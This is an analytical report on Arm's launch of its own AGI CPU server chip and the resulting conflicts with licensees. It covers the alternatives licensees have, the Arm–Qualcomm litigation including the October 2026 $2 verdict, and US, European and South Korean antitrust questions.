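Qualcomm has accused Arm in court of withholding technical help that Arm owed under Qualcomm's license. Even an architecture licensee, then, can depend on Arm for technical help as well as the right to use the instruction set. But the dispute concerns Qualcomm's own cores and began before the AGI CPU, so it isn't evidence that Arm has reduced support to help its server chip.

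### Using what licensees disclose

Arm and its customers plan four to six years ahead. Amazon might tell Arm how many cores it wants in a future Graviton, how much memory bandwidth they need and when it plans to release the chip. Arm needs this information to design a suitable core, but it would also help Arm choose the size, price and release date of a competing processor.

Confidentiality clauses normally limit what a supplier can do with such information, but a breach would be hard to prove. If Arm released a chip with the same number of cores as a licensee's, it could say it had responded to the same demand. Haas has said Arm watched core counts rise before it decided to make its own chip. Arm could have seen that trend in public products such as Graviton, without any confidential information.

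Many companies that serve competing customers use a firewall, a set of rules that keeps one team from seeing what another team's customers disclose. When Nellis asked about access, Haas described delivery schedules but not a firewall. Arm says it has policies for conflicts of interest, but these are general and may not separate the chip designers from the people who meet licensees.

Complete separation would be difficult under Arm's current structure. Awad announced both the AGI CPU and CSS N4, and told reporters that Arm can offer a customer individual designs, a subsystem or a finished chip. Executives responsible for all three would have to know a good deal about both sides of the business. A firewall could still keep licensees' detailed plans away from the engineers who design Arm's chips.

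Zuhair expects some customers to become more reluctant to share their designs with Arm. Sharing less would reduce the risk of Arm copying them, but Arm would also know less about what they need, so its next cores might suit them less well. Nvidia can keep most of Vera's core design to itself. Microsoft would find that harder because Arm designs and assembles most of Cobalt.

### What the endorsements said

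For the AGI CPU's launch, Arm published statements from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia alongside those from its customers and suppliers. The table compares the four companies' statements with those of three other chip companies.

| Company | What it said about the AGI CPU | What else it praised |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Nothing | Graviton and its work with Arm |
| Nvidia | Nothing | A partnership of nearly two decades |
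| MediaTek | Nothing | Arm's open ecosystem |
| Google | It can lead to new kinds of specialized computing | Its own Axion processor |
| Microsoft | It strengthens the Arm ecosystem | Compute subsystems and its own Cobalt processor |
| Marvell | It gives customers more choice | Its own custom chips and connections |
| Broadcom | It makes Arm technology available to more customers | Its own custom chips and networking |

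Arm's largest server licensees were willing to make statements for the launch, which they probably wouldn't have done if they had been about to leave Arm. But their statements don't show that they welcomed a new competitor. Oracle was almost as general, calling the chip an important milestone, and it became a customer within three months, so whether a company had ordered the chip by March was a poor guide to what it would do later.

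Qualcomm, Apple and Ampere are not on Arm's list of supporters, though Arm's controlling shareholder owns Ampere. Intel's contract manufacturing business did provide a statement, presumably because it wants to make chips for Arm, but the head of Intel's data center business was dismissive.

Haas doesn't expect every licensee to buy the chip. He told Thompson that he would be "perfectly fine" if Amazon kept building Graviton and never bought one.

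Licensees have continued to sign contracts. Arm's results announcement reported that it had sold 16 compute subsystem licenses to 10 companies by mid-2025. AlphaSense counted four more in the September 2026 quarter, when some customers committed early. They may trust Arm, or they may want to secure prices and delivery dates before its chip business grows.

Nvidia's sale of its last Arm shares is weak evidence of a rift. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia sells off final Arm shares, but licensing deals will continue* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold 1.1 million shares, worth about $140 million, in the last months of 2025. Arm had not yet announced the AGI CPU, although the press had been reporting on the project since February of that year. Nvidia doesn't need shares to keep its licenses, and it launched its Arm-based Vera CPU soon after the sale.

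### Own cores, RISC-V or x86

A licensee that no longer trusts Arm can design its own cores, move to RISC-V or buy x86 processors. The times below are rough estimates for a large company's servers.

| Alternative | Likely time | Main cost | What it would still need from Arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own cores for Arm's instruction set | About five years with a new team | Hundreds of engineers, or the purchase of a company that has them | An architecture license and some support |
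| RISC-V | Five to ten years for most work | New cores and a great deal of software | Nothing |
| x86 | Months where the software already runs on x86 | Intel's or AMD's profit margin, and loss of its own design | Nothing |

Licensees can design their own cores, but doing so can take years and cost a lot. Qualcomm paid $1.4 billion for Nuvia, and the first laptops with Nuvia's cores reached customers in 2024, five years after Nuvia began working with Arm. Nvidia has now designed its own server cores for Vera. A company that does this no longer has to wait for Arm's cores and can tell Arm less about its plans. But it still pays royalties, and Arm decides whether to grant new architecture licenses. Amazon could afford this more easily than a start-up, but it would be spending heavily to replace cores that already work well.

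RISC-V would remove the need for a license from Arm, but a company would still have to design its own cores or license them from another supplier. In December 2025, Qualcomm bought Ventana Micro Systems, a start-up that designs RISC-V server cores. ByteDance is working on both Arm and RISC-V processors and could use progress with one to bargain over the other.

Software is the greater obstacle for RISC-V, as it was for Arm in servers. RISC-V may overcome it faster, because many cloud programs already run on two instruction sets. Google said in 2025 that it had adapted about 30,000 of its programs to run on both x86 and Arm, partly with automated tools that could also help adapt them to a third instruction set. Nvidia announced the same year that it would bring CUDA, its software for programming accelerators, to RISC-V processors. This would let a RISC-V chip manage Nvidia's accelerators,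 but companies would still have to adapt their databases and other server programs to RISC-V.

Returning to x86 is the quickest alternative. Amazon, Google and Microsoft already operate large numbers of x86 servers, and much of their software still runs on them. But in a shortage they may not be able to buy enough chips. They would also lose control over the design, because Intel and AMD don't generally license x86 to companies that want to make their own processors.

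Nvidia has secured more influence over x86 than most customers could. In September 2025 it agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel, and Intel agreed to make x86 server processors to Nvidia's requirements and connect them to Nvidia's accelerators with NVLink. Fintool's *Nvidia's $13B Portfolio Shakeup* (2026) put the value of the Intel stake at about $7.9 billion at the end of 2025. The deal gives Nvidia another source of processors if its relationship with Arm deteriorates, though it still expects to sell far more of its Arm-based CPUs.

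A licensee that moved to x86 would also still depend on suppliers that compete with it. AMD and Intel both sell accelerators, so Nvidia would be buying from a rival either way. RISC-V is the only one of the three alternatives that no chip company owns, but it is the least ready for most servers.

Threatening to leave may help even a licensee that would rather stay. Arm depends on a few large customers, so a large cloud company can bargain for terms that a start-up couldn't get. It could ask for a firm delivery date for CSS V4, a ban on showing its plans to Arm's chip designers, and regular checks by an outside auditor. Amazon, Google and Microsoft would be in the strongest position to demand these terms before they commit to their next generation of Arm cores.

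## What have courts and regulators found?

In October 2026, a Delaware jury found that Arm had breached its license agreement with Qualcomm and intentionally interfered with Qualcomm's relationship with Meta, now the AGI CPU's lead customer. The jury awarded Qualcomm only $2, but Qualcomm wants the judge to suspend the royalties it pays Arm for up to five years, which could cost Arm more than it makes on its first chip. By early December 2026, no court or regulator had found that Arm held an illegal monopoly, and none had ruled on the AGI CPU.

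### The 2021 case against Nvidia

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two US competition authorities, considered a similar conflict of interest when Nvidia tried to buy Arm, and sued to stop the purchase in December 2021. The FTC argued that Nvidia's rivals needed Arm's designs for their own chips, and that owning Arm would give Nvidia both the means and a reason to weaken those rivals.

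The FTC also worried that Nvidia might use the product plans licensees shared with Arm, or that licensees might stop sharing them. It expected Arm to drop work that would help licensees but hurt Nvidia's products.

Nvidia and Arm argued to Britain's Competition and Markets Authority that x86 processors dominated servers, so an owner that weakened Arm's licensees would mostly help Intel and AMD. Nvidia also offered commitments about how it would run Arm's licensing, but the regulator said they wouldn't remove its concerns. Nvidia gave up its purchase of Arm in February 2022, before any judge had ruled on the FTC's challenge.

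| The FTC's concern about Nvidia | Does it apply to Arm's own chip? |
|---|---|
| It would compete with companies that need Arm's designs | Yes, in server processors |
| It would gain more from chip sales than it lost in royalties | Partly, because Arm still depends on royalties and license fees |
| It would see its rivals' confidential plans | Yes |
| It would steer Arm's research towards its own products | Possibly, starting with the next server cores |
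| It would harm competition in Arm-based processors for cloud companies | Possibly |
| It would harm competition in driver-assistance and networking chips | No, because Arm sells only a server processor |

Nvidia's revenue was about ten times Arm's at the time, so it could have given up a lot of Arm's royalties to protect its own chip sales. Arm has less incentive to do this now because royalties are its main source of income.

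US merger law lets the FTC challenge a purchase before any harm occurs if the purchase may substantially lessen competition. Arm entered the server market by developing a chip, not by buying a competitor, and companies are normally free to develop chips without permission. To challenge that business, the FTC would have to rely on other laws and show that Arm had used unlawful methods to keep rivals out or gain power over a market.

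### Nuvia's license

Arm's dispute with Qualcomm began over Nuvia, the server start-up that Qualcomm bought in March 2021. Nuvia had signed an architecture license with Arm in September 2019, which a buyer couldn't take over without Arm's consent. Qualcomm planned to continue the Nuvia engineers' work under its own 2013 license.

Much of the disagreement was about money. Cyprus Mail's *Arm CEO downplays ambitions to make its own chip in Qualcomm case* (2024) reports that jurors saw documents describing Nuvia's royalty rates as "many multiples" of Qualcomm's. Arm estimated internally that it could lose $50 million in revenue because of the acquisition. It offered to let Qualcomm use Nuvia's designs on Nuvia's terms, including the higher rates, but Qualcomm refused.

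Arm terminated Nuvia's license effective March 1, 2022, and sued Qualcomm and Nuvia that August. It asked the court to order them to stop using and destroy the technology developed under Nuvia's license. According to Arm, that technology included Oryon, the family of cores that Qualcomm designs for laptops, phones and cars.

Arm was reasonably concerned that it would find it harder to charge customers different rates if a large company could buy a start-up and move its designs to a cheaper license. But the remedy it sought also worried other licensees. Futurum Group's *Litigation SITREP* noted that Arm was claiming broad rights over cores that licensees design themselves, and that the same argument could in theory apply to Apple's cores.

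### The 2024 verdict and the 2025 judgment

The case went to trial in Delaware in December 2024. The jury decided that Qualcomm hadn't breached Nuvia's license and that Qualcomm's own license covered its processors that use Nuvia's designs. It couldn't agree on whether Nuvia had breached the license.

Judge Maryellen Noreika upheld the verdict on September 30, 2025. Her opinion describes evidence that work on the four disputed processors began after the acquisition, the earliest in July 2021. Arm's messages also supported Qualcomm's reading of the contract. According to Noreika, senior Arm employees thought in January 2021 that Qualcomm had a "reasonably bombproof" license. Arm's chief executive complained internally that Nuvia's license had left a way to "blow a hole" in Arm's revenue plan.

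Noreika then ruled for Nuvia on the question that had divided the jury, because Arm hadn't proved it was harmed. Arm argued that unlicensed use of its technology damaged its licensing business, but it called no other market participants to support this and had refused to disclose its contracts with other licensees. Qualcomm could point out that Arm's licensing and royalty revenue had reached record levels after Arm ended Nuvia's license.

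Arm might have done better by arguing that it lost royalties, but Noreika ruled that it hadn't disclosed this theory in time. After the trial, Arm argued that it was entitled to nominal damages, a token sum for a breach that causes no measurable loss. Noreika rejected that too, because Arm had accepted throughout the case that it needed to prove harm.

Arm appealed to the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit the next day. Qualcomm still listed the case as open in its July 2026 quarterly report. If the appeal succeeds, Qualcomm's right to use some of its cores could be in doubt again. If it fails, other architecture licensees will have some reassurance, though their contracts may be worded differently.

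### What Haas told the jury about chips

Qualcomm's lawyers also asked about Arm's own chip plans at the 2024 trial. They presented documents suggesting that Arm had considered designing chips, according to Stocktwits' *Arm Stock Slips As Court Room Battle With Qualcomm Kicks Off* (2024), which relayed a Reuters report. Haas told the jurors, "We don't build chips. We've never built chips." He acknowledged exploring strategic options but said Arm remained focused on licensing.

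Haas was describing what Arm did at the time, 15 months before it announced the AGI CPU. But the press first reported on the chip only two months after he testified, so Arm's plans may have been further along than the jurors would have guessed.

In its own suit against Arm, Qualcomm asked to add details of the rumored chip from those reports and contrast them with Haas's testimony, according to Laptop Mag's *Qualcomm accuses Arm of 'misrepresenting intentions' in update to second legal battle*. That was an opposing party's accusation, and the October 2026 verdict didn't include a finding that Haas had misled anyone.

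### Qualcomm's own suit

Qualcomm sued Arm separately in April 2024, before the first case reached trial. It accused Arm of withholding items that the architecture license required Arm to supply. Tom's Hardware's *Qualcomm wins architecture breach verdict against Arm but gets just $2* identifies the items as software patches and tools for verifying processors, including the Arm Compliance Kit.

A licensee that designs its own cores uses these tools to check that the cores follow Arm's instruction set. A core may run most programs correctly but mishandle a rare combination of instructions, which could make software written for other Arm-based chips fail. If the tests contain errors, the licensee needs Arm's corrections to tell whether a failed test means its core is faulty.

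On October 22, 2024, Arm formally accused Qualcomm of breaching the license by marketing processors with Nuvia's technology, asking Arm for help with them, and suing Arm. Arm gave Qualcomm 60 days to fix the alleged breaches and claimed the right to terminate the license if Qualcomm didn't.

That period ended on December 21, one day after the jury in the first case sided with Qualcomm. Arm withdrew the notice on January 8, 2025. It said it had no current plan to terminate the license but reserved its rights while the litigation continued.

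Qualcomm expanded its suit several times before trial. Qualcomm's July 2026 report and coverage of the verdict describe six main allegations, which may not exactly match the six claims before the jury.

| Qualcomm's allegation | When Qualcomm raised it | Result in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Arm withheld items it owed under the architecture license | April 2024 | Jury found a breach of that license, $1 |
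| Arm improperly tried to terminate the architecture license | December 2024 | Probably rejected as a separate claim |
| Arm improperly publicized its attempt to terminate | December 2024 | Probably rejected as a separate claim |
| Arm interfered with customer relationships, including Meta's | By September 2025 | Jury found intentional interference with Meta, $1 |
| Arm didn't offer other licenses at commercially reasonable prices and terms | June 2025 | Rejected |
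| Arm didn't negotiate some architecture license terms in good faith | March 2026 | Probably rejected as a separate claim |

The claim about commercially reasonable prices concerned a separate agreement, which covers technology such as Arm's ready-made cores. The only contract claim Qualcomm won was about the architecture license, so the jury must have rejected the pricing claim. The other rejected claims are harder to identify because Qualcomm may have used the same events to support more than one claim, and some of those events may have helped it win the two claims that succeeded.

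After the 2025 judgment, Qualcomm (2025) said its pending suit concerned a broader pattern of behavior by Arm, including trying to "better position Arm's own products" over those of long-standing partners. Arm's products at the time included the cores it licenses, which compete with Qualcomm's Oryon, so Qualcomm wasn't necessarily referring to a future server chip.

### The October 2026 verdict

The trial began on October 5, 2026, and lasted five days. Qualcomm sought potentially billions of dollars in damages, according to Dunya News' *Qualcomm, Arm head to court again in high-stakes contract dispute* (2026). On October 13, the jury awarded $1 on each of two claims and rejected the other four.

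Both companies declared victory. Qualcomm emphasized that the jury had confirmed a breach of contract. Qualcomm had argued that it needed Arm's validation materials and software fixes to test its processors, and that Arm's conduct complicated talks with customers. Arm had disputed this and argued that Qualcomm hadn't proved significant financial harm, according to EconoTimes' *Qualcomm Wins Two Claims Against Arm, but Jury Awards Just $2*.

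Qualcomm won on whether Arm had done something wrong, but it asked for billions and received $2 because it failed to persuade the jury that it had lost a measurable amount of money. Arm's shares fell by only 1% after the trial, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Elmarasztalták az Armot a Qualcomm elleni perben* (2026), so investors didn't seem very worried.

Other licensees may care more about the breach than the award. The verdict supports the concern that a license with fixed royalties doesn't guarantee good technical support, even for a company that designs its own cores. But the dispute predates the AGI CPU, so the verdict doesn't show that Arm withheld support to help its server chip.

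### What did Arm do about Meta?

Diaz (2026) reported in *Qualcomm awarded $2 in battle against Arm* that the interference took place in 2024. Arm's threat to terminate the license that October is the most likely cause. Qualcomm accused Arm of publicizing the threat, and Dunya News listed leaked licensing threats among the issues for the trial.

Such a threat could affect a customer even if Arm never carried it out. Meta would have to commit to a new processor years before it needed the chips in large numbers. It would have good reason to hesitate if Qualcomm might lose its license within 60 days or a court might order Qualcomm to destroy the design.

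Reports describe the harmed business somewhat differently. Law360's *Qualcomm Secures $2 In License Breach, Interference Trial* refers to Qualcomm's economic relationship with Meta. An EE Times summary in Design & Reuse's *Qualcomm Wins Key Claims Against Arm, but Damages Total Just $2* says that Arm interfered with the commercialization of Qualcomm's Oryon processors. Both could be right if Meta was considering a product with Oryon cores.

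Meta later became the lead customer for the AGI CPU, which raises the possibility that Arm drove away a competitor to win Meta's business. The dates are consistent with this. Arm sent its notice in October 2024, and by February 2025 the press was naming Meta as the first major customer for Arm's planned chip. Qualcomm has also been developing its own server processor.

But there are other explanations. Meta has long used Qualcomm's chips in its headsets, so the relationship wasn't only about servers. Arm also had a reason unrelated to Meta to threaten the license, since it was about to go to trial over Nuvia and wanted Qualcomm to pay higher royalties. The word "intentionally" doesn't establish Arm's motive either, because under California law, which governs the license, a company's interference can count as intentional if it knows its actions are substantially certain to cause disruption,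 even if that isn't its aim.

The jury found that Arm wrongly interfered with the relationship between Meta and Qualcomm, an Arm competitor. It did not find that Arm did so to sell the AGI CPU. The $1 award suggests that Qualcomm did not prove it had lost a large order from Meta.

### Five years without royalties

Qualcomm says a clause in the license could free it from royalties for five years after a breach by Arm. Before the trial, Bonggolto (2026) reported in *Qualcomm and Arm are back in court* that Qualcomm wanted to freeze its payments for that long. Noreika has to decide whether to allow this, and for how long. She had not ruled when EE Times reported on the verdict in late October.

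The clause is valuable to Qualcomm because the company could gain a large benefit from it without proving an equally large loss. HardverFokusz.hu reports that the license currently runs until 2033, so a five-year suspension starting in early 2027 would cover most of the remaining term.

Neither company publishes how much Qualcomm pays in royalties. Arm disclosed in its 2023 prospectus that Qualcomm provided 11% of its revenue, or about $295 million a year, but that figure included license fees. The table shows what a suspension would cost at three assumed royalty levels.

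| Assumed yearly royalties from Qualcomm | Loss over five years | Share of Arm's fiscal 2026 royalties |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $500 million | 4% |
| $200 million | $1 billion | 8% |
| $300 million | $1.5 billion | 12% |

A suspension at the middle royalty level would cost more than the roughly $700 million gross profit Arm could make on its first $2 billion of AGI CPUs. The cost could be higher because Arm's royalties have grown since 2023. It could be lower if the clause covers only the architecture license, because Qualcomm pays for Arm's ready-made cores under a separate agreement.

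Arm could argue that a breach worth $1 is too minor to trigger such an expensive clause. Qualcomm could answer that the two companies agreed on the clause because losses from poor support are hard to measure. Noreika may also have to decide when the suspension would start and whether Arm can avoid it by supplying what it withheld.

Her 2025 opinion might help Arm. In it, she held that a company claiming breach of contract under California law must prove it was harmed, and she rejected Arm's late request for nominal damages. Arm could argue that the same rule defeats Qualcomm's claim, since the jury awarded only $1. But that decision depended partly on what Arm had agreed to before trial, and the second jury may have had different instructions. Either company could appeal after the final judgment, so Arm may not know for a long time whether it has lost the royalties.

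### Inquiries in Europe, South Korea and the US

Bloomberg reported in March 2025 that Qualcomm had also complained about Arm to the European Commission, the Korea Fair Trade Commission and the FTC. Qualcomm argued that Arm was restricting access to its technology after more than 20 years of open licensing. Arm dismissed this as an attempt to gain an advantage in the companies' commercial dispute.

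A complaint is weak evidence because any company can make one, and Qualcomm had a lot to gain from pressuring Arm. The European Commission doesn't have to open a formal investigation when it receives one.

South Korea's regulator went further and searched Arm's Seoul office in November 2025. Regulators use searches to collect documents before deciding whether a company has broken the law. The search was four months before Arm launched the AGI CPU, so sales of the chip can't have prompted it, but the evidence could still be relevant to how Arm treats licensees that now compete with it.

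On May 15, 2026, less than two months after the launch, Bloomberg reported, partly from anonymous sources, that the FTC was investigating Arm. The FTC can demand documents and testimony, then close the inquiry, negotiate a settlement or sue. In 2021 the FTC had to predict how Nvidia would behave if Nvidia owned Arm, but now it can examine what Arm did while preparing to sell its own chip.

### What would make it an illegal monopoly?

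A breach of contract, an inquiry and an illegal monopoly are separate matters, and Arm could have breached a contract without coming close to holding an illegal monopoly.

| | What it means | Where Arm stood in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contract breach | Arm failed to do something it had promised one customer | A jury found a breach of Qualcomm's license |
| Open inquiry | A regulator is collecting evidence | The FTC and South Korea's regulator had looked into Arm |
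| Illegal monopoly | Arm gained or kept power over a market by unlawful means | No court or regulator had found this |

Having a monopoly isn't in itself illegal in the US, so the FTC would have to show that Arm had power over a market and used improper means to gain or keep it. The result could depend on how the FTC defines that market. US courts rarely find monopoly power when a company has less than half of a market's sales. Arm-based chips made up just over 10% of server processors in 2025, by TrendForce's estimate, and none of them were AGI CPUs.

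Arm looks much more powerful if the market is defined as licenses to its own instruction set, because only Arm can grant them. In 2021 the FTC defined a fairly narrow market of Arm-based processors sold to cloud companies, which left out x86. Arm could argue that this is too narrow, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft also buy large numbers of x86 processors. The FTC could reply that moving software between Arm and x86 takes so long that x86 doesn't limit what Arm can charge or demand.

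Even with a narrow market, the FTC would have trouble challenging a simple refusal to help a competitor. The US Supreme Court has said that companies generally have no duty to deal with their rivals. It made an exception in 1985, when it ruled against a ski company that had stopped selling a profitable joint ticket with a smaller competitor. A licensee would have its best chance if Arm ended support that it had long provided at a profit, and did so to weaken a rival rather than for a good business reason.

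Qualcomm helped make antitrust cases over licensing harder to win. The FTC sued it in 2017, partly because it wouldn't license patents to rival makers of modem chips. A federal appeals court ruled for Qualcomm in 2020, holding that it had no antitrust duty to license those rivals and that any broken licensing promises should be dealt with under contract and patent law. Arm could use the same reasoning to argue that its dispute with Qualcomm belongs in contract law, though the ruling doesn't bind courts in other parts of the US.

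Licensees might do better in Europe, where courts can treat a "margin squeeze" as an abuse if the supplier is dominant. Arm would create one if it raised its royalties so much that an efficient licensee could no longer make a profit at the price Arm charges for its own chip. In 2009 the US Supreme Court rejected such claims unless the supplier already has a duty to deal with the rival or sells its own product at an illegally low price. There is no public evidence that Arm has squeezed licensees, and doing so would be difficult while existing contracts fix most of its data center royalty rates.

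In 2016, South Korea's regulator fined Qualcomm about 1 trillion won, partly for refusing to license patents properly to rival chipmakers. The country's Supreme Court upheld the fine in 2023. An argument that worked for Qualcomm in the US therefore might not work for Arm in South Korea.

### What could a court or regulator order?

In a contract case, the court can order Arm to pay damages or supply what it promised, and Qualcomm asked for both. An order to deliver test tools would help Qualcomm design its processors, but it wouldn't give Amazon or Microsoft any new rights, because they have their own contracts with Arm.

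A competition authority could impose rules that protect every licensee. It could require Arm to give licensees new cores when its own chip designers get them, offer them equal technical support, and keep their plans away from the team that designs the AGI CPU. The authority would need staff with enough technical knowledge to check that Arm complied, especially on the quality of support.

Separating Arm's chip business from its licensing business would remove most of the conflict of interest, but courts usually want strong evidence before taking a step as drastic as breaking up a company. The separated chip company would have to pay royalties like any other licensee and would lose its close access to Arm's core designers.

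Fines are more likely in Europe and South Korea than in the US, where the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first antitrust violation. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide yearly revenue. Arm's fiscal 2026 revenue was about $4.9 billion, so the maximum fine would be about $490 million, roughly what Arm would lose if its royalties fell by $100 million a year for five years.

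Licensees can also bring their own antitrust suits in the US, and those that win receive three times their proven losses. Qualcomm's $2 award shows why this may not help them much. A licensee would have to prove both how much it lost because of Arm's conduct and that Arm harmed competition in the whole market.
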